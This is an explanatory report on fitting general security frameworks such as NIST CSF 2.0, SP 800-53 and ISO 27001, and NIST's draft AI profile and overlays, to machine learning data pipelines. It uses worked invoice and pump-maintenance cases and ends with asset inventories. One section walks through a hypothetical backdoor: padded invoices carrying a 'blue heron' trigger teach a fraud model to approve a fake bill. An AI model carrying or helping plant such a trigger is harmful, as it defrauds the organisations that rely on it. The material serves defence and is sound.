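# Applying general cybersecurity control frameworks to machine learning data pipelines

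## What is a control framework, and what is a machine learning data pipeline?

A cybersecurity control framework is an organised list of security outcomes or safeguards, meant for any organisation and any computer system. Each safeguard, such as restricting who can open a database or logging who opened it, is called a *control*. A machine learning data pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into a working model and keeps the model up to date. The steps include collecting and cleaning data, training and deploying the model, gathering feedback, and retraining. The frameworks were developed around ordinary software and records, and organisations now also apply them to these pipelines.

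Much of this carries over easily. The usual ways of restricting access to a folder still work when the folder holds training data. The trouble is that a machine learning pipeline processes data, as a payroll system does, but also uses it to determine how the software will behave.

### Outcomes, controls and certificates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory federal agency, publishes the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). The current version, CSF 2.0, is a hierarchy of outcomes with six functions, divided into 22 categories and then 106 subcategories (NIST, 2024).

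| Function | Outcome in brief | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Leaders set, communicate and monitor a security strategy | 6 | 31 |
| Identify | The organisation understands its current risks | 3 | 21 |
| Protect | The organisation uses safeguards against those risks | 5 | 22 |
| Detect | Staff find and analyse possible attacks | 2 | 11 |
| Respond | Staff act on an incident | 4 | 13 |
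| Recover | Staff restore what the incident damaged | 2 | 8 |

More than a quarter of the subcategories concern governance. The two categories closest to a data pipeline are small, with seven subcategories in Asset Management (under Identify) and four in Data Security (under Protect). NIST intends the list to cover AI systems as well as cloud and mobile ones, and warns readers against treating it as a checklist of actions. According to Malatji (2025), in *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework*, the subcategories give the "what" and the accompanying "informative references" point to the "how".

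The Data Security subcategory PR.DS-01, for example, reads in full: "The confidentiality, integrity, and availability of data-at-rest are protected." Data at rest is data in storage. Data moving across a network and data in use by a program each have their own subcategory. PR.DS-01 does not mention encryption, passwords or backups, so an organisation that wants to know what to do has to follow a reference to another document.

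That document is often NIST's SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). It is a catalogue of controls grouped into 20 families, from Access Control to Supply Chain Risk Management. NIST issued a minor update, Release 5.2.0, in August 2025. Like the CSF, the catalogue is general, and NIST wrote it for every type of computing platform, including weapons systems and industrial machinery. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, contains the *baselines*, which are standard starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

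One of the controls behind PR.DS-01 is SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest. CSF Tools' *SC-28* reproduces the control's wording, which requires an organisation to protect stored information but lets it choose which information to cover and whether to protect its confidentiality, integrity or both. A machine learning team might choose to protect the integrity of raw training data, label files and saved model weights. Suitable mechanisms include cryptography and write-once storage, which prevents anyone from overwriting a saved file. A supplementary requirement, SC-28(1), makes cryptography compulsory for the information the organisation lists.

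A team can implement SC-28 fully and still leave its label files exposed if it forgets to name them as information the control must protect. SC-28 and SC-28(1) are only in the moderate and high baselines, so a team that classes its training store as low-impact starts without either.

SC-28 also doesn't cover availability, which PR.DS-01 does. Such gaps are normal. The unofficial table in Open Security Architecture's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* links more than a dozen controls to this one subcategory, including CP-09 on backups and SI-07 on detecting unauthorised changes to software and information. NIST also circulated its own draft table of such links, but NIST's *Out for Comment* (2024) promises only that a listed control meets "at least part" of the subcategory. Implementing SC-28 alone is therefore not enough to achieve PR.DS-01.

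ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages security. It sets out requirements for an *information security management system*, meaning the policies, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation chooses its own safeguards and keeps improving them (ISO/IEC, 2022). An organisation can pay an accredited outside body to certify that it conforms, and to claim conformity it must meet every requirement in Clauses 4 to 10. But PECB, a training and certification company, explains that each organisation decides which of the controls in Annex A apply to it, and justifies every inclusion and exclusion in a document called the Statement of Applicability. Organisations certified under the 2013 version had until 31 October 2025 to move to the 2022 version, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*.

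Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate and run quite different controls. A customer who wants to know whether a supplier protects its training data learns little from the certificate and more from the Statement of Applicability.

Organisations commonly use several of these documents together, and published tables called crosswalks help them move from one to another. NIST cautions that a crosswalk does not establish equivalence, and that making one can involve subjective judgement. Organisations can also adapt a general framework to their circumstances. A *profile* selects and ranks CSF outcomes for one setting, and an *overlay* tailors SP 800-53 controls to one kind of system. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* that NIST has been drafting both for AI.

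### Who can write to the data?

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five US and foreign partner agencies, divides the life of an AI system into six stages, from planning to monitoring. A slightly finer division helps show who can write to the data (add, change or delete it) at each point, which is the most important question for security.

Suppose a company wants a model that reads suppliers' invoices and either approves each one or holds it for a human. Its data pipeline starts with **collection**. The company scrapes business documents from the web, buys sample invoices from a data vendor, and pulls its own archive of past invoices. The people who can write to this data include the vendor, the vendor's sources, every supplier who has ever billed the company, and anyone who can publish a page that the scraper visits. NSA warns that users of web-scale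 datasets cannot assume they are clean, accurate or free of malicious content.

During **cleaning**, engineers run scripts that remove duplicates, strip out personal details and convert everything to one format. Those who can write to the data at this stage are the engineers, the accounts that run their scripts, and the maintainers of the software libraries the scripts use. Deleting rows counts as writing, because a filter that quietly drops one kind of invoice changes what the model will learn. NSA advises saving each lasting change as a new entry and documenting it, so that someone can later work out what happened.

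**Labelling** attaches the right answer to each example, here "honest" or "fraudulent". Employees, contractors or another model may do it. If a model does it, that model's developer also has some influence over the labels. A label is tiny compared with the document it describes, but flipping it trains the model to give the wrong answer for the whole document.

In **training**, a program reads the examples and repeatedly adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs fit the labels. Nobody needs to edit the dataset at this stage, but the engineers who configure the run choose which files go in and how often the program reads each one. Anyone who can write to the folder of finished weights can replace the model. Deleting a bad example after training does not remove its influence from the weights.

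Few companies would train such a model from scratch. They would more likely take an existing one and put it through **fine-tuning**, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The company's specialists write that dataset, along with anyone whose ratings of the model's answers are used in the training. Anyone who could write to the original developer's data can also influence the fine-tuned model indirectly. NSA warns that bad material can compromise both the model trained on it and any later model built on top. It advises getting assurances from the developer about the training data, and being cautious about using a model that comes without them.

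**Evaluation** means running the model on examples kept out of training. If those examples leak into the training data, the test will measure what the model has memorized. Whoever assembles the test set decides what counts as good performance.

After **deployment**, suppliers write the invoices that the model reads, and the company's staff write its instructions and any reference documents it looks up. These inputs affect the model's output without changing its weights. During **feedback**, clerks overrule some of the model's decisions, and the system logs the results, which become training data for the next version. NSA wants organisations to repeat their testing whenever new data or user feedback goes into a model, and to handle that feedback as securely as the original training data. Where the system takes actions by itself, its own behaviour also generates records. *Data Governance for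 Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a loop in which data shapes a model, the model drives an agent, and the agent's actions become new data.

Outsiders write data to the pipeline mostly at its two ends, collection and feedback, and they have permission to do so. For example, an invoice archive must accept invoices from suppliers to be useful, even though refusing them would make it more secure.

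### Poisoned data, and why it differs from bad code

Security specialists usually describe data protection with three words, all of which appear in PR.DS-01. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can read the data. *Integrity* means that nobody has changed the data without authorisation. *Availability* means that authorised people can access the data when they need it. If a competitor copies the invoice archive, the company has lost confidentiality; if an intruder edits the archive, it has lost integrity; if the disk fails and there is no backup, it has lost availability.

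Data that is exactly as its author left it has integrity in this sense, even if it is false. NSA uses a broader definition, taken from a US intelligence community lexicon, which includes how far an organisation can trust data because of its *provenance*, the record of where the data came from and what people did to it. The narrow sense fits SC-28 and similar controls better, because write-once storage and cryptographic checks prevent or detect changes to data but do not test its quality on arrival.

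*Data poisoning* means putting harmful examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Some attackers only want the model to perform worse. A more careful attacker wants a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a certain *trigger*.

Imagine that a fraudulent supplier spends a year sending small, slightly padded invoices, each with the words "blue heron" in the reference line. The sums are trivial, so the clerks pay, and the archive records every one of these invoices as honest. The company trains its model on the archive, and the model picks up an association between "blue heron" and honest invoices. Then the supplier sends a large bill for goods that never existed, with "blue heron" in the reference line, and the model approves it. Without those two words the model would have held the same bill. The padded invoices are the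 poison, the learned association is the backdoor and the phrase is the trigger. (How many invoices it would take depends on the model and the training, and researchers have run experiments on such questions.)

No one broke into anything. Every invoice arrived by the normal route, every file is unaltered, and an assessor checking SC-28 would find the control satisfied.

To commit the same fraud in an ordinary program, a dishonest programmer would have to add a line of code that approves any invoice containing "blue heron". Reviewers might miss the line for years, but it would have an author and a date, and a colleague who read it would know what it did. The fraudulent supplier adds no such line. The code that runs the model is the same with or without a backdoor, and the difference is in the weights, which are numbers that no reviewer can read the way a programmer reads code. The NSA writes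 that machine learning models "learn their decision logic from data", so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. Most organisations would never let a supplier edit their source code, but write access to training data is a weak and indirect form of write access to the program.

### What "verifying outcomes" can mean

If reviewing the code is not enough, the natural alternative is to check the results. People in security and machine learning both talk about verifying outcomes, but they can mean at least three different things, and mixing them up causes much confusion.

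To an auditor, assessing a control usually means checking that it works. NIST's draft guide to using the CSF (2026) shows how to get from a CSF outcome to the SP 800-53 controls that help achieve it, and then to the procedures for assessing each control. For SC-28, an assessor might inspect the storage settings and then try to overwrite a training file from an account that should not have write access. If the attempt fails, the control works, but the blue heron invoices are still in the file.

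A machine learning engineer is more likely to mean checking that a trained model behaves as intended. NSA lists model testing both for the stage where developers build a model and for the stage after it. For the later stage, it also recommends adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model fail) and, "when appropriate and possible", formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. Our company might run its model on 5,000 invoices from outside the training data and find that it judges nearly all of them correctly. That would be evidence about similar invoices, but if none of the 5,000 contains the trigger, the model with the backdoor may score just as well as a clean one.

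The company could also check whether a single output is right. Before paying an invoice that the model has approved, it could match the invoice against a purchase order and a delivery record. A procedure that accepts or rejects an output without relying on the model that produced it is called a *checker*. This one would stop the large blue heron bill even though the company did not know about the trigger or the poisoned archive, because nobody ordered the goods and nothing arrived.

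Checking outputs is attractive because a clerk with a purchase order can do it without knowing who wrote to the archive, who labelled it or where the original model came from, all of which are hard to establish in a pipeline with so many writers. The clerk still needs purchase orders and delivery records that haven't been falsified, but protecting those is a more familiar security problem. If a company can check every output its model produces, does it still need to trust the *model layer*, the trained weights and the code that runs them?

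## How have general frameworks been adapted to AI systems?

NIST's two drafts for AI, the Cyber AI Profile and a series of SP 800-53 overlays, are meant to help companies adapt their existing security controls to data pipelines. A company usually already has controls for its payroll, email and customer records, and has to decide which of them will work for the pipeline as they are and which it must change.

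Both projects changed their names in autumn 2026. An executive order of 29 September requires US departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the overlay project took its new name on 20 October, and NIST left its earlier publications unchanged. Only the vocabulary is different, and the project still covers chatbots and ordinary predictive models. "SI" was already the code for the System and Information Integrity family of controls in SP 800-53, so the "SI" in control SI-07 does not stand for "Super Intelligence".

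### How the Cyber AI Profile works

Megas and colleagues, from NIST and the non-profit research organisation MITRE, considered each of the 106 CSF subcategories under three headings. *Secure*, the most relevant to a data pipeline, is about protecting an organisation's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers. *Defend* is about using AI in security work, such as sorting through alerts. *Thwart* is about withstanding attackers who use AI.

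Under each heading, every subcategory has a priority from 1 to 3. Priority 1 (high) marks outcomes to work on first, 2 (moderate) marks those to take up next, and 3 (foundational) marks those that the organisation still needs, though usually less urgently. Each subcategory also has a list of considerations specific to AI. Where none were identified, the entry reads "standard cybersecurity practices apply", meaning that the organisation's existing security programme is enough. A separate column contains advice that applies under more than one heading, along with the SP 800-53 controls that NIST's crosswalk links to the subcategory.

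ID.RA-07 is the subcategory on managing changes and assessing their risks. The shared advice is to keep version records of hardware, software, settings and training data, because it is hard to predict how a change to an AI system will affect it. Under Secure, the priority is 2, and the accompanying explanation is that it may be impossible to know what a change to a model will do without making it and testing the result. Under Defend and Thwart, the priority is 1, but the advice is only to follow standard practice. The linked controls include CM-04, on analysing the impact of changes.

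If an engineer at the company with the invoice model rewrites the script that removes duplicate invoices from the training data, a colleague could read the new script and confirm that it works. In an ordinary system, that would be enough to approve the change. But the colleague can't tell from the script how the retrained model will treat a padded invoice. To find out, the company would have to train a copy and compare its decisions with those of the old model.

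Megas and colleagues set the priorities using published research, expert opinion and public workshops. They call this "a subjective exercise" and used no scoring formula to produce the numbers. An organisation can raise or lower any priority to suit its circumstances.

The Secure entries still show roughly how much the authors think AI changes. The table counts these entries for Identify and Protect, the CSF functions that contain Asset Management and Data Security, respectively.

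| Priority under Secure | Identify | Protect | Both | AI-specific advice | Standard practices, with a reason for the priority | Standard practices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (high) | 6 | 7 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (moderate) | 7 | 7 | 14 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (foundational) | 8 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 21 | 22 | 43 | 24 | 4 | 15 |

The authors saw no need for a new method under Secure in 19 of the 43 entries. This count slightly overstates how much stays the same, since six of the 15 "standard practices only" entries have some AI-related advice in the shared column, such as patching machine learning libraries.

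All 15 of those entries have priority 3, and only one other entry does. In practice, the priority mostly reflects how much AI changes an outcome, not how much harm a failure would cause. PR.AA-03, on authenticating users and services, has priority 3, yet an intruder who logs in as an engineer could replace the model's weights without knowing anything about machine learning. A team that postpones every priority 3 entry would be making a serious mistake. Megas and colleagues warn that "foundational" does not mean low priority, and they assume that the organisation has a working security programme before it uses the profile.

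For the four entries in the table's second-to-last column, the authors think the job is the same but matters more. ID.RA-09, for example, is about checking that hardware and software are authentic before buying or using them. The methods don't change, but the check becomes more important because buyers can see so little of what is inside a third party's AI tools. PR.DS-01, which covers stored data, is the only one of the four with priority 1.

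Some of the AI-specific advice would surprise an experienced administrator. The usual remedy for a bad software release is to go back to the previous version. According to the advice on PR.IR-03 (resilience), this may not work for a model, because earlier versions may have the same weakness, and the organisation may then need to build a new one. The advice on ID.RA-02 (threat intelligence) is to follow academic publications, because new ways of manipulating models often appear there first.

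### How the overlays work

The profile can identify changes to a team's model as a concern, but it doesn't specify what the team's controls should look like, which the overlays are meant to do. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the first overlay, which covers using and fine-tuning predictive AI. The outline includes a three-step method.

NIST starts with AI 100-2e2025, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems and ways to mitigate them, and maps these to SP 800-53 controls. It then identifies which of those controls an organisation should already have, assuming it has implemented the whole moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the selected controls to a use case. Tailoring can mean changing the wording of the requirement, filling in a blank that the control normally leaves to the organisation, or adding to the "Discussion", the explanatory text that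 accompanies each control.

The overlay is designed for systems that already have the baseline controls, so adding it to a low-impact training store would not supply the ones the store lacks. For the same reason, the overlay may include a control enhancement, NIST's term for a supplementary requirement, without the basic control it supplements. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives and plans to revisit the question.

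The outline contains 11 tailored entries as samples and names 48 more controls and enhancements that NIST might include. Five of the 11 samples cover controls already in the moderate baseline. Tailoring them still makes sense, because a company can restrict access to its file servers, as the baseline requires, without considering who can overwrite a model.

NIST makes modest changes to these 11 sample controls. It adds explanatory text to all of them but leaves the requirements themselves unchanged. In SA-15(01), on quality metrics, for instance, NIST uses the discussion section to state that organisations are not expected to deploy models that miss their own targets. Only RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, also gets a suggested schedule, with scans when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

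### A worked case: predicting machine failures

One of the outline's two use cases is predictive maintenance. A model analyses sensor data from equipment, predicts which parts will fail, and issues work orders for repairs. The organisation then updates the model based on the maintenance the equipment actually needed. The data is proprietary, and the model may run on the organisation's own computers or in a third party's cloud.

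Suppose a water company uses such a system for its 200 pumps. Sensors record vibration and temperature, and a contractor repairs the pumps and reports what was wrong with each one. Those reports become labels for the next version of the model. Four controls show how the selection would work here, though NIST has tailored only the first.

AC-06, Least Privilege, means giving each user or program only the access it needs. It is in the moderate baseline, and the outline extends the control's explanation to models and pipelines as well as people. NIST suggests giving separate identities to training pipelines, the services that run the model and the programs that monitor it, and limiting each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. At the water company, the training program could read the sensor history but not alter it. The deployed model could issue work orders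 but not overwrite its own weights. The contractor could add repair reports but not edit old ones, so someone who stole the contractor's password could reach only the reports.

SI-07, which covers the integrity of software, firmware and information, is on the list of proposed controls but has no tailored text. The general control requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to whatever the organisation specifies. The water company might compute a *hash* of each day's sensor file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compute it again before training. It could do the same for the weights. SI-07 is also in the moderate baseline, so the company presumably has the tools already. It needs advice from an overlay on which parts of the pipeline to cover, which NIST has not yet written.

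SI-10(05) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. NIST has proposed it without tailoring it, and the overlay would be adding a control that is not in the moderate baseline. The water company could accept readings only from registered sensors, in the expected units, and repair reports only through the contractor's app. This is feasible because the company knows everyone who supplies its data. In the outline's other use case, a model screens job applicants' résumés and learns from later interviews and hires. An employer can require a file format, but it can't restrict applications to people it already trusts.

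SR-04, Provenance, is also outside the moderate baseline and only proposed. It requires an organisation to document and maintain the history of its systems, components and associated data. For each training example, the water company would record which sensor produced the readings, which technician wrote the report, how the cleaning scripts changed the data, and which model versions were trained on the result.

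Now suppose the contractor, who is paid per repair, starts reporting worn bearings in healthy pumps. The contractor uses its own account, sends the reports through the approved app, and doesn't alter the files afterwards. AC-06, SI-07 and SI-10(05) all work as intended, but the next model still learns to order unnecessary repairs. SR-04 would let the company trace the false reports and identify the affected models, but only after someone became suspicious. SI-04(02), one of the tailored entries, offers a better chance of catching the contractor early. NIST's new explanation of it calls for automated methods to identify attempts to poison the model, but doesn't specify which methods.

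The case is harder still when another company hosts the model in the cloud, because the water company may not have access to the weights file and so may be unable to hash it. The water company can ask the provider to apply SI-07, but it then has to rely on the provider's word or an outside assessment.

### Where the drafts stand

Neither project has a final text. NIST took comments on the profile until 30 January 2026, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists three further working sessions in April and May. In November, after the change of name, the profile's status was still "Reviewing Comments". Megas and colleagues labelled the December 2025 text a preliminary draft and warned that significant changes were possible, so the counts above may change in the next version.

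The overlays are behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target to April to June 2026. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October, the outline was still the newest overlay text there. NIST plans five volumes, covering the general method, predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents, and hopes to finish them all in 2027 if it has the resources.

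The overlay for AI developers is the most relevant one for anyone who trains models, but in October it was still only a proposed use case. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as a mapping from SP 800-53 controls to the practices in two other NIST documents for AI developers. The January outline covers using and fine-tuning a model, so it offers little to a company that trains one from scratch.

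The attack taxonomy from which the overlays begin is changing. On 9 November, NIST released a draft with the same title, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), and is taking comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on AI agents, with a new index for them. Controls in the overlays are chosen by matching them to attacks, so a new list of attacks could change the selection. The volume on agents would probably change most.

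### Other standards and laws

Organisations can use SP 800-218A, an earlier NIST publication, without waiting for NIST's drafts. It sets out secure development practices for generative AI and other large, general-purpose models. Other options are the international standards ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27090 and the European standard ETSI EN 304 223. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for security.

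| Document | What it is | Force | On training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | NIST's general secure-development practices, extended for AI developers | Voluntary | Check data for poisoning and tampering before use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an AI management system | Voluntary, with certification | Controls on data quality and provenance |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on security threats to AI systems | Voluntary, no certification | Poisoning is among the threats |
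| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security requirements for AI models and systems | Voluntary | Document data, models and prompts |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Legal duties for high-risk AI systems | Binding in the EU | Measures against poisoning, where appropriate |

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001 but is about managing AI responsibly in general, including its effects on people outside the organisation. As with ISO/IEC 27001, the certificate alone does not show a customer how training data is covered, so the customer has to read the Statement of Applicability. ISO/IEC 27090 deals more directly with security, but it is guidance, so a customer cannot demand a certificate for it.

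ETSI, a European standards body, wrote EN 304 223 specifically for AI. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Much of the standard still resembles the CSF, including the principles on tracking assets, securing the supply chain and monitoring the system.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names data poisoning, which general security laws rarely do, but leaves the choice of measures open. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including screening job applicants. An employer in the EU with a system like the one in NIST's recruitment case therefore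 has about a year to prepare.

### Extend the general frameworks, or write new ones?

These documents reflect a disagreement about where to start. NIST takes a general framework and adds what AI requires. The alternative is to start with AI systems and the ways they fail, and write controls based on those.

The argument for extending general frameworks to AI is largely practical. An AI system runs on ordinary servers, networks and user accounts, and its security depends on theirs. NIST points out that many organisations already use SP 800-53 and have people and procedures for planning its controls and assessing whether they work. A separate AI framework would require a second set of people and procedures, and would probably lead to arguments over which framework covers the file server that holds the training data. NIST also says its general risk management process applies to any type of information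 system "without modification". In the profile, 19 of the 43 entries call for no new method, which gives the argument some support, although that judgement came from people whose task was to adapt the CSF.

NIST is taking the same approach to incident response. After a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update to SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to handling security incidents, as future work. It also listed new resources for model developers, which suggests that participants did not expect an update to be enough. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) similarly refers to the CSF throughout while describing "novel considerations" that come from AI agents acting on their own.

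The first argument for AI-specific frameworks is that models fail differently from other systems. Megas and colleagues themselves describe AI vulnerabilities as harder to predict, identify and verify than those of other systems, and note that some are inherent in the model or its training data. The dishonest pump contractor is a problem of this kind. Most general controls separate people who have permission from people who don't, so they don't stop a contractor who has permission.

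Someone who goes through an existing list of outcomes and asks what AI changes about each will write useful notes on every item, but may never notice that an item is missing from the list.

In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied language models that companies rent as cloud services. They derived six security goals without starting from a framework, by working out who is involved in such a service, what each party could do to the others, and what security each would want. They then compared these goals clause by clause with seven groups of frameworks and regulations. None of the seven groups covered what the researchers call *service integrity* from the customer's side.

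Service integrity means, roughly, that customers get the model they pay for. Let $M^*$ be the model in the contract and $S$ whatever the provider actually runs. For every request $x$ in the customer's workload, Zhou and colleagues require that

$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon,$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two models' distributions of possible answers and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The definition compares distributions because a language model can give different answers to the same request. A second condition is that the charge matches the provider's published prices.

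The danger for the water company would be that its provider could quietly replace the contracted model with a cheaper one. Predictions would get worse even though nobody had broken into a system or tampered with the company's data. The company could do little about this alone. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider.

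This is good evidence for reconsidering who might attack whom. It is weaker evidence for AI-specific frameworks, because Zhou and colleagues also found no counterpart to service integrity in taxonomies that focus on the model. A new framework that covers only attacks on models could have the same gap as an old one.

Extending a framework can also mean adding to it, not only annotating it. When NIST adapted its secure-development practices for AI in SP 800-218A, it added a practice on confirming the integrity of training data before use. It could do the same with the overlays, and in the January outline it invites reviewers to propose controls that SP 800-53 doesn't contain. So far, all 59 controls and enhancements in the outline come from SP 800-53.

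## Which parts of the pipeline count as assets?

Whichever framework a company uses, many of its controls apply only to things the company has listed. SC-28 protects the stored information that the organisation names, and SI-07 covers the files it specifies. The CSF covers the list itself under Asset Management (ID.AM), which includes data, hardware, software, services and people. Most companies already keep some version of such a list. The invoice company's list would show the training server and the archive database, but it would probably leave out most of what determines how the model behaves.

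### What an ordinary inventory misses

| Asset | Why an inventory misses it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | They may be a single column in a larger file | Changing them changes the answers the model learns |
| In-memory transformations | They exist only while the training program runs | The model learns from altered data that nobody saved |
| Hyperparameters (training settings, such as how many times the program reads the data) | They are a few lines in a settings file | Different settings produce a different model |
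| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | They look like temporary files | A thief can use one almost as well as the finished model |
| Weights | They are a data file, with no installer or licence key | They are the model |
| Evaluation sets | Testers keep them apart from business data | Anyone who edits them can make a bad model look good |
| Feedback data | It sits among the system logs | It becomes training data for the next version |
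| Lists of web addresses | The company has the list but not the pages | The pages can change after someone approves the list |

In-memory transformations are easy to overlook because they leave no file behind. A training program might shrink scanned invoices, rotate a few, and repeat the rare fraudulent examples so that they make up more of the training data. NSA's advice to save altered data as a new entry covers only lasting changes, so a company following that advice alone would have no record of these steps. NIST's Cyber AI Profile covers them too, by telling organisations to track such transformations as metadata.

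The last row of the table describes a common way to share large image collections, in which the publisher distributes web addresses and captions and each user downloads the pictures. Two companies that download in different months may get different pictures from the same list, even though the list's hash is the same. Anyone who controls one of the pages can write to the dataset, including someone who buys a lapsed domain. A company that uses such a list should treat its downloaded copy as the asset and record each item's hash and download time.

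### How NIST adapts asset management

Megas and colleagues give three of the seven ID.AM subcategories priority 1 under Secure. They see no need for new methods to inventory hardware, software and suppliers' services, but warn that it isn't always obvious when a purchased product contains AI.

ID.AM-07 (priority 1), which covers inventories of data and metadata, is the most important subcategory for a pipeline. It applies to "designated data types", so the organisation decides what it covers. A company that designates only customer records and payroll can meet the outcome without listing any training files. The AI-specific advice is to record the provenance of AI datasets and any conditions attached to the data, such as consent and use agreements, and to take extra care with data that comes from outside or is reused for another purpose. The invoice archive is both, because suppliers sent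 the invoices to get paid and the company is using them to train a model.

According to the same entry, modified data could be a sign of poisoning. Modification alone is a weak signal because cleaning scripts modify data all the time. It becomes useful once the inventory records the expected changes, so that unexplained ones stand out. The blue heron invoices would still pass this check because nobody modified them.

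ID.AM-03 (priority 1) calls for maintaining a map of network communication and data flows. Megas and colleagues suggest dividing traffic into four groups: people inside the organisation, ordinary automated jobs, internal AI tools, and everything from outside. They also see value in monitoring traffic to model registries and dataset sources, which might reveal a supply chain attack. If the invoice company's training server normally downloads from one registry and one night contacts another, the map gives staff a reason to investigate. It would not help them detect a fraudulent supplier who uses the normal invoice portal.

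ID.AM-05 (priority 2) covers ranking assets by importance. The draft says AI systems will need new classifications, because a training dataset contributes directly to what the system does and to its weaknesses, but it doesn't propose any. A simple approach is to rank a dataset by what depends on it. An archive of paid invoices would normally rank low, since the business could run for weeks without it. Once the archive is used to train the model that approves payments, an unnoticed change to it could do more damage than losing it.

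ID.AM-08 (priority 1) covers managing assets throughout their life cycles. Megas and colleagues stress data quality because a mistake in one dataset can spread to every process that uses it. The end of the life cycle is also hard to manage, because a company can delete purchased data when its licence expires, but models trained on that data remain in use. The company has to know which models those are before deciding whether to retrain them.

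### A complete entry for one dataset

Suppose the invoice company has also fine-tuned a language model on its archive to draft emails to suppliers. An inventory entry for the archive might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Supplier invoices, version 7, frozen on 1 September 2026 |
| Contents | 412,000 invoices from 2021 to 2026, each labelled "honest" or "fraudulent" |
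| Owner | Head of accounts payable; the data engineering team maintains the files |
| Source | 371,000 from the company's own archive; 41,000 bought from a data vendor in March 2026 |
| Who can write to it | Suppliers, the vendor, payment clerks (labels), the account that runs the cleaning scripts |
| Licence and conditions | Archive: privacy officer approved training use. Vendor's invoices: internal training only, until March 2029; licence text stored with the data |
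| Location and hash | Training store, folder 7; SHA-256 hash beginning 5e0c71, full value in the signed record |
| Labels | "Honest" if a clerk paid the invoice and nobody later disputed it; the fraud team labelled 2,300 as "fraudulent" by hand |
| Stored transformations | Duplicate filter 2.3 removed 18,400 invoices; masking script 1.1 replaced bank account numbers with invented ones |
| In-memory transformations | Training program shrinks scanned pages and repeats each fraudulent example five times |
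| Classification | Confidential; high importance for integrity |
| Models that depend on it | Invoice screener 4.0 (in use) and 4.1 (in testing); email assistant 1.0 (in use) |
| Related evaluation set | 5,000 invoices from the same archive, excluded from this dataset by invoice number |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the vendor reports a problem |

As the row on labels shows, an invoice counts as honest if a clerk paid it and nobody objected. A supplier who sends small bills that nobody queries therefore effectively determines the labels as well as the contents of the documents. An engineer who had to fill in that row might have noticed that the blue heron fraud was possible before anyone committed it.

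Most of the other rows would help only after the fraud came to light. The company could then see that it needed to examine two versions of the screener, as well as the email assistant, which few people would think to check while investigating a false invoice.

### Machine-readable inventories

A company with hundreds of datasets needs inventory entries that software can search. Ordinary software already has a format for this called the *software bill of materials*, which is a structured list of a program's components with their versions and licences. When someone finds a flaw in a library, a company can search its bills of materials for every product that contains that library.

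The two main formats now cover AI. In CycloneDX's machine learning bill of materials, a model is a component with a name, version and licence. It can also have a *model card*, a structured description of its training datasets, settings and known limitations. SPDX 3.0 has an AI profile and a dataset profile, each a set of fields for one kind of item (unlike a CSF profile). The dataset profile includes fields for how the data was collected and processed, known biases and sensitive personal information. SPDX can also record that a model was trained on one dataset and tested on another, so users can look up which models used a bad dataset. Neither format has an obvious place for "who can write to it", so the invoice company would have to add that as a custom field.

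A format doesn't help if nobody recorded the information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. For each model, an open-source tool built a CycloneDX bill of materials from the model's public page and scored its completeness out of 100.

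| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

The average score of 54.31 overstates the quality of the documentation. Almost every model earned the same 28 points, before penalties, for required fields and basic metadata. Although 99.99% of models had text in the description field, only 211 had more than placeholder text.

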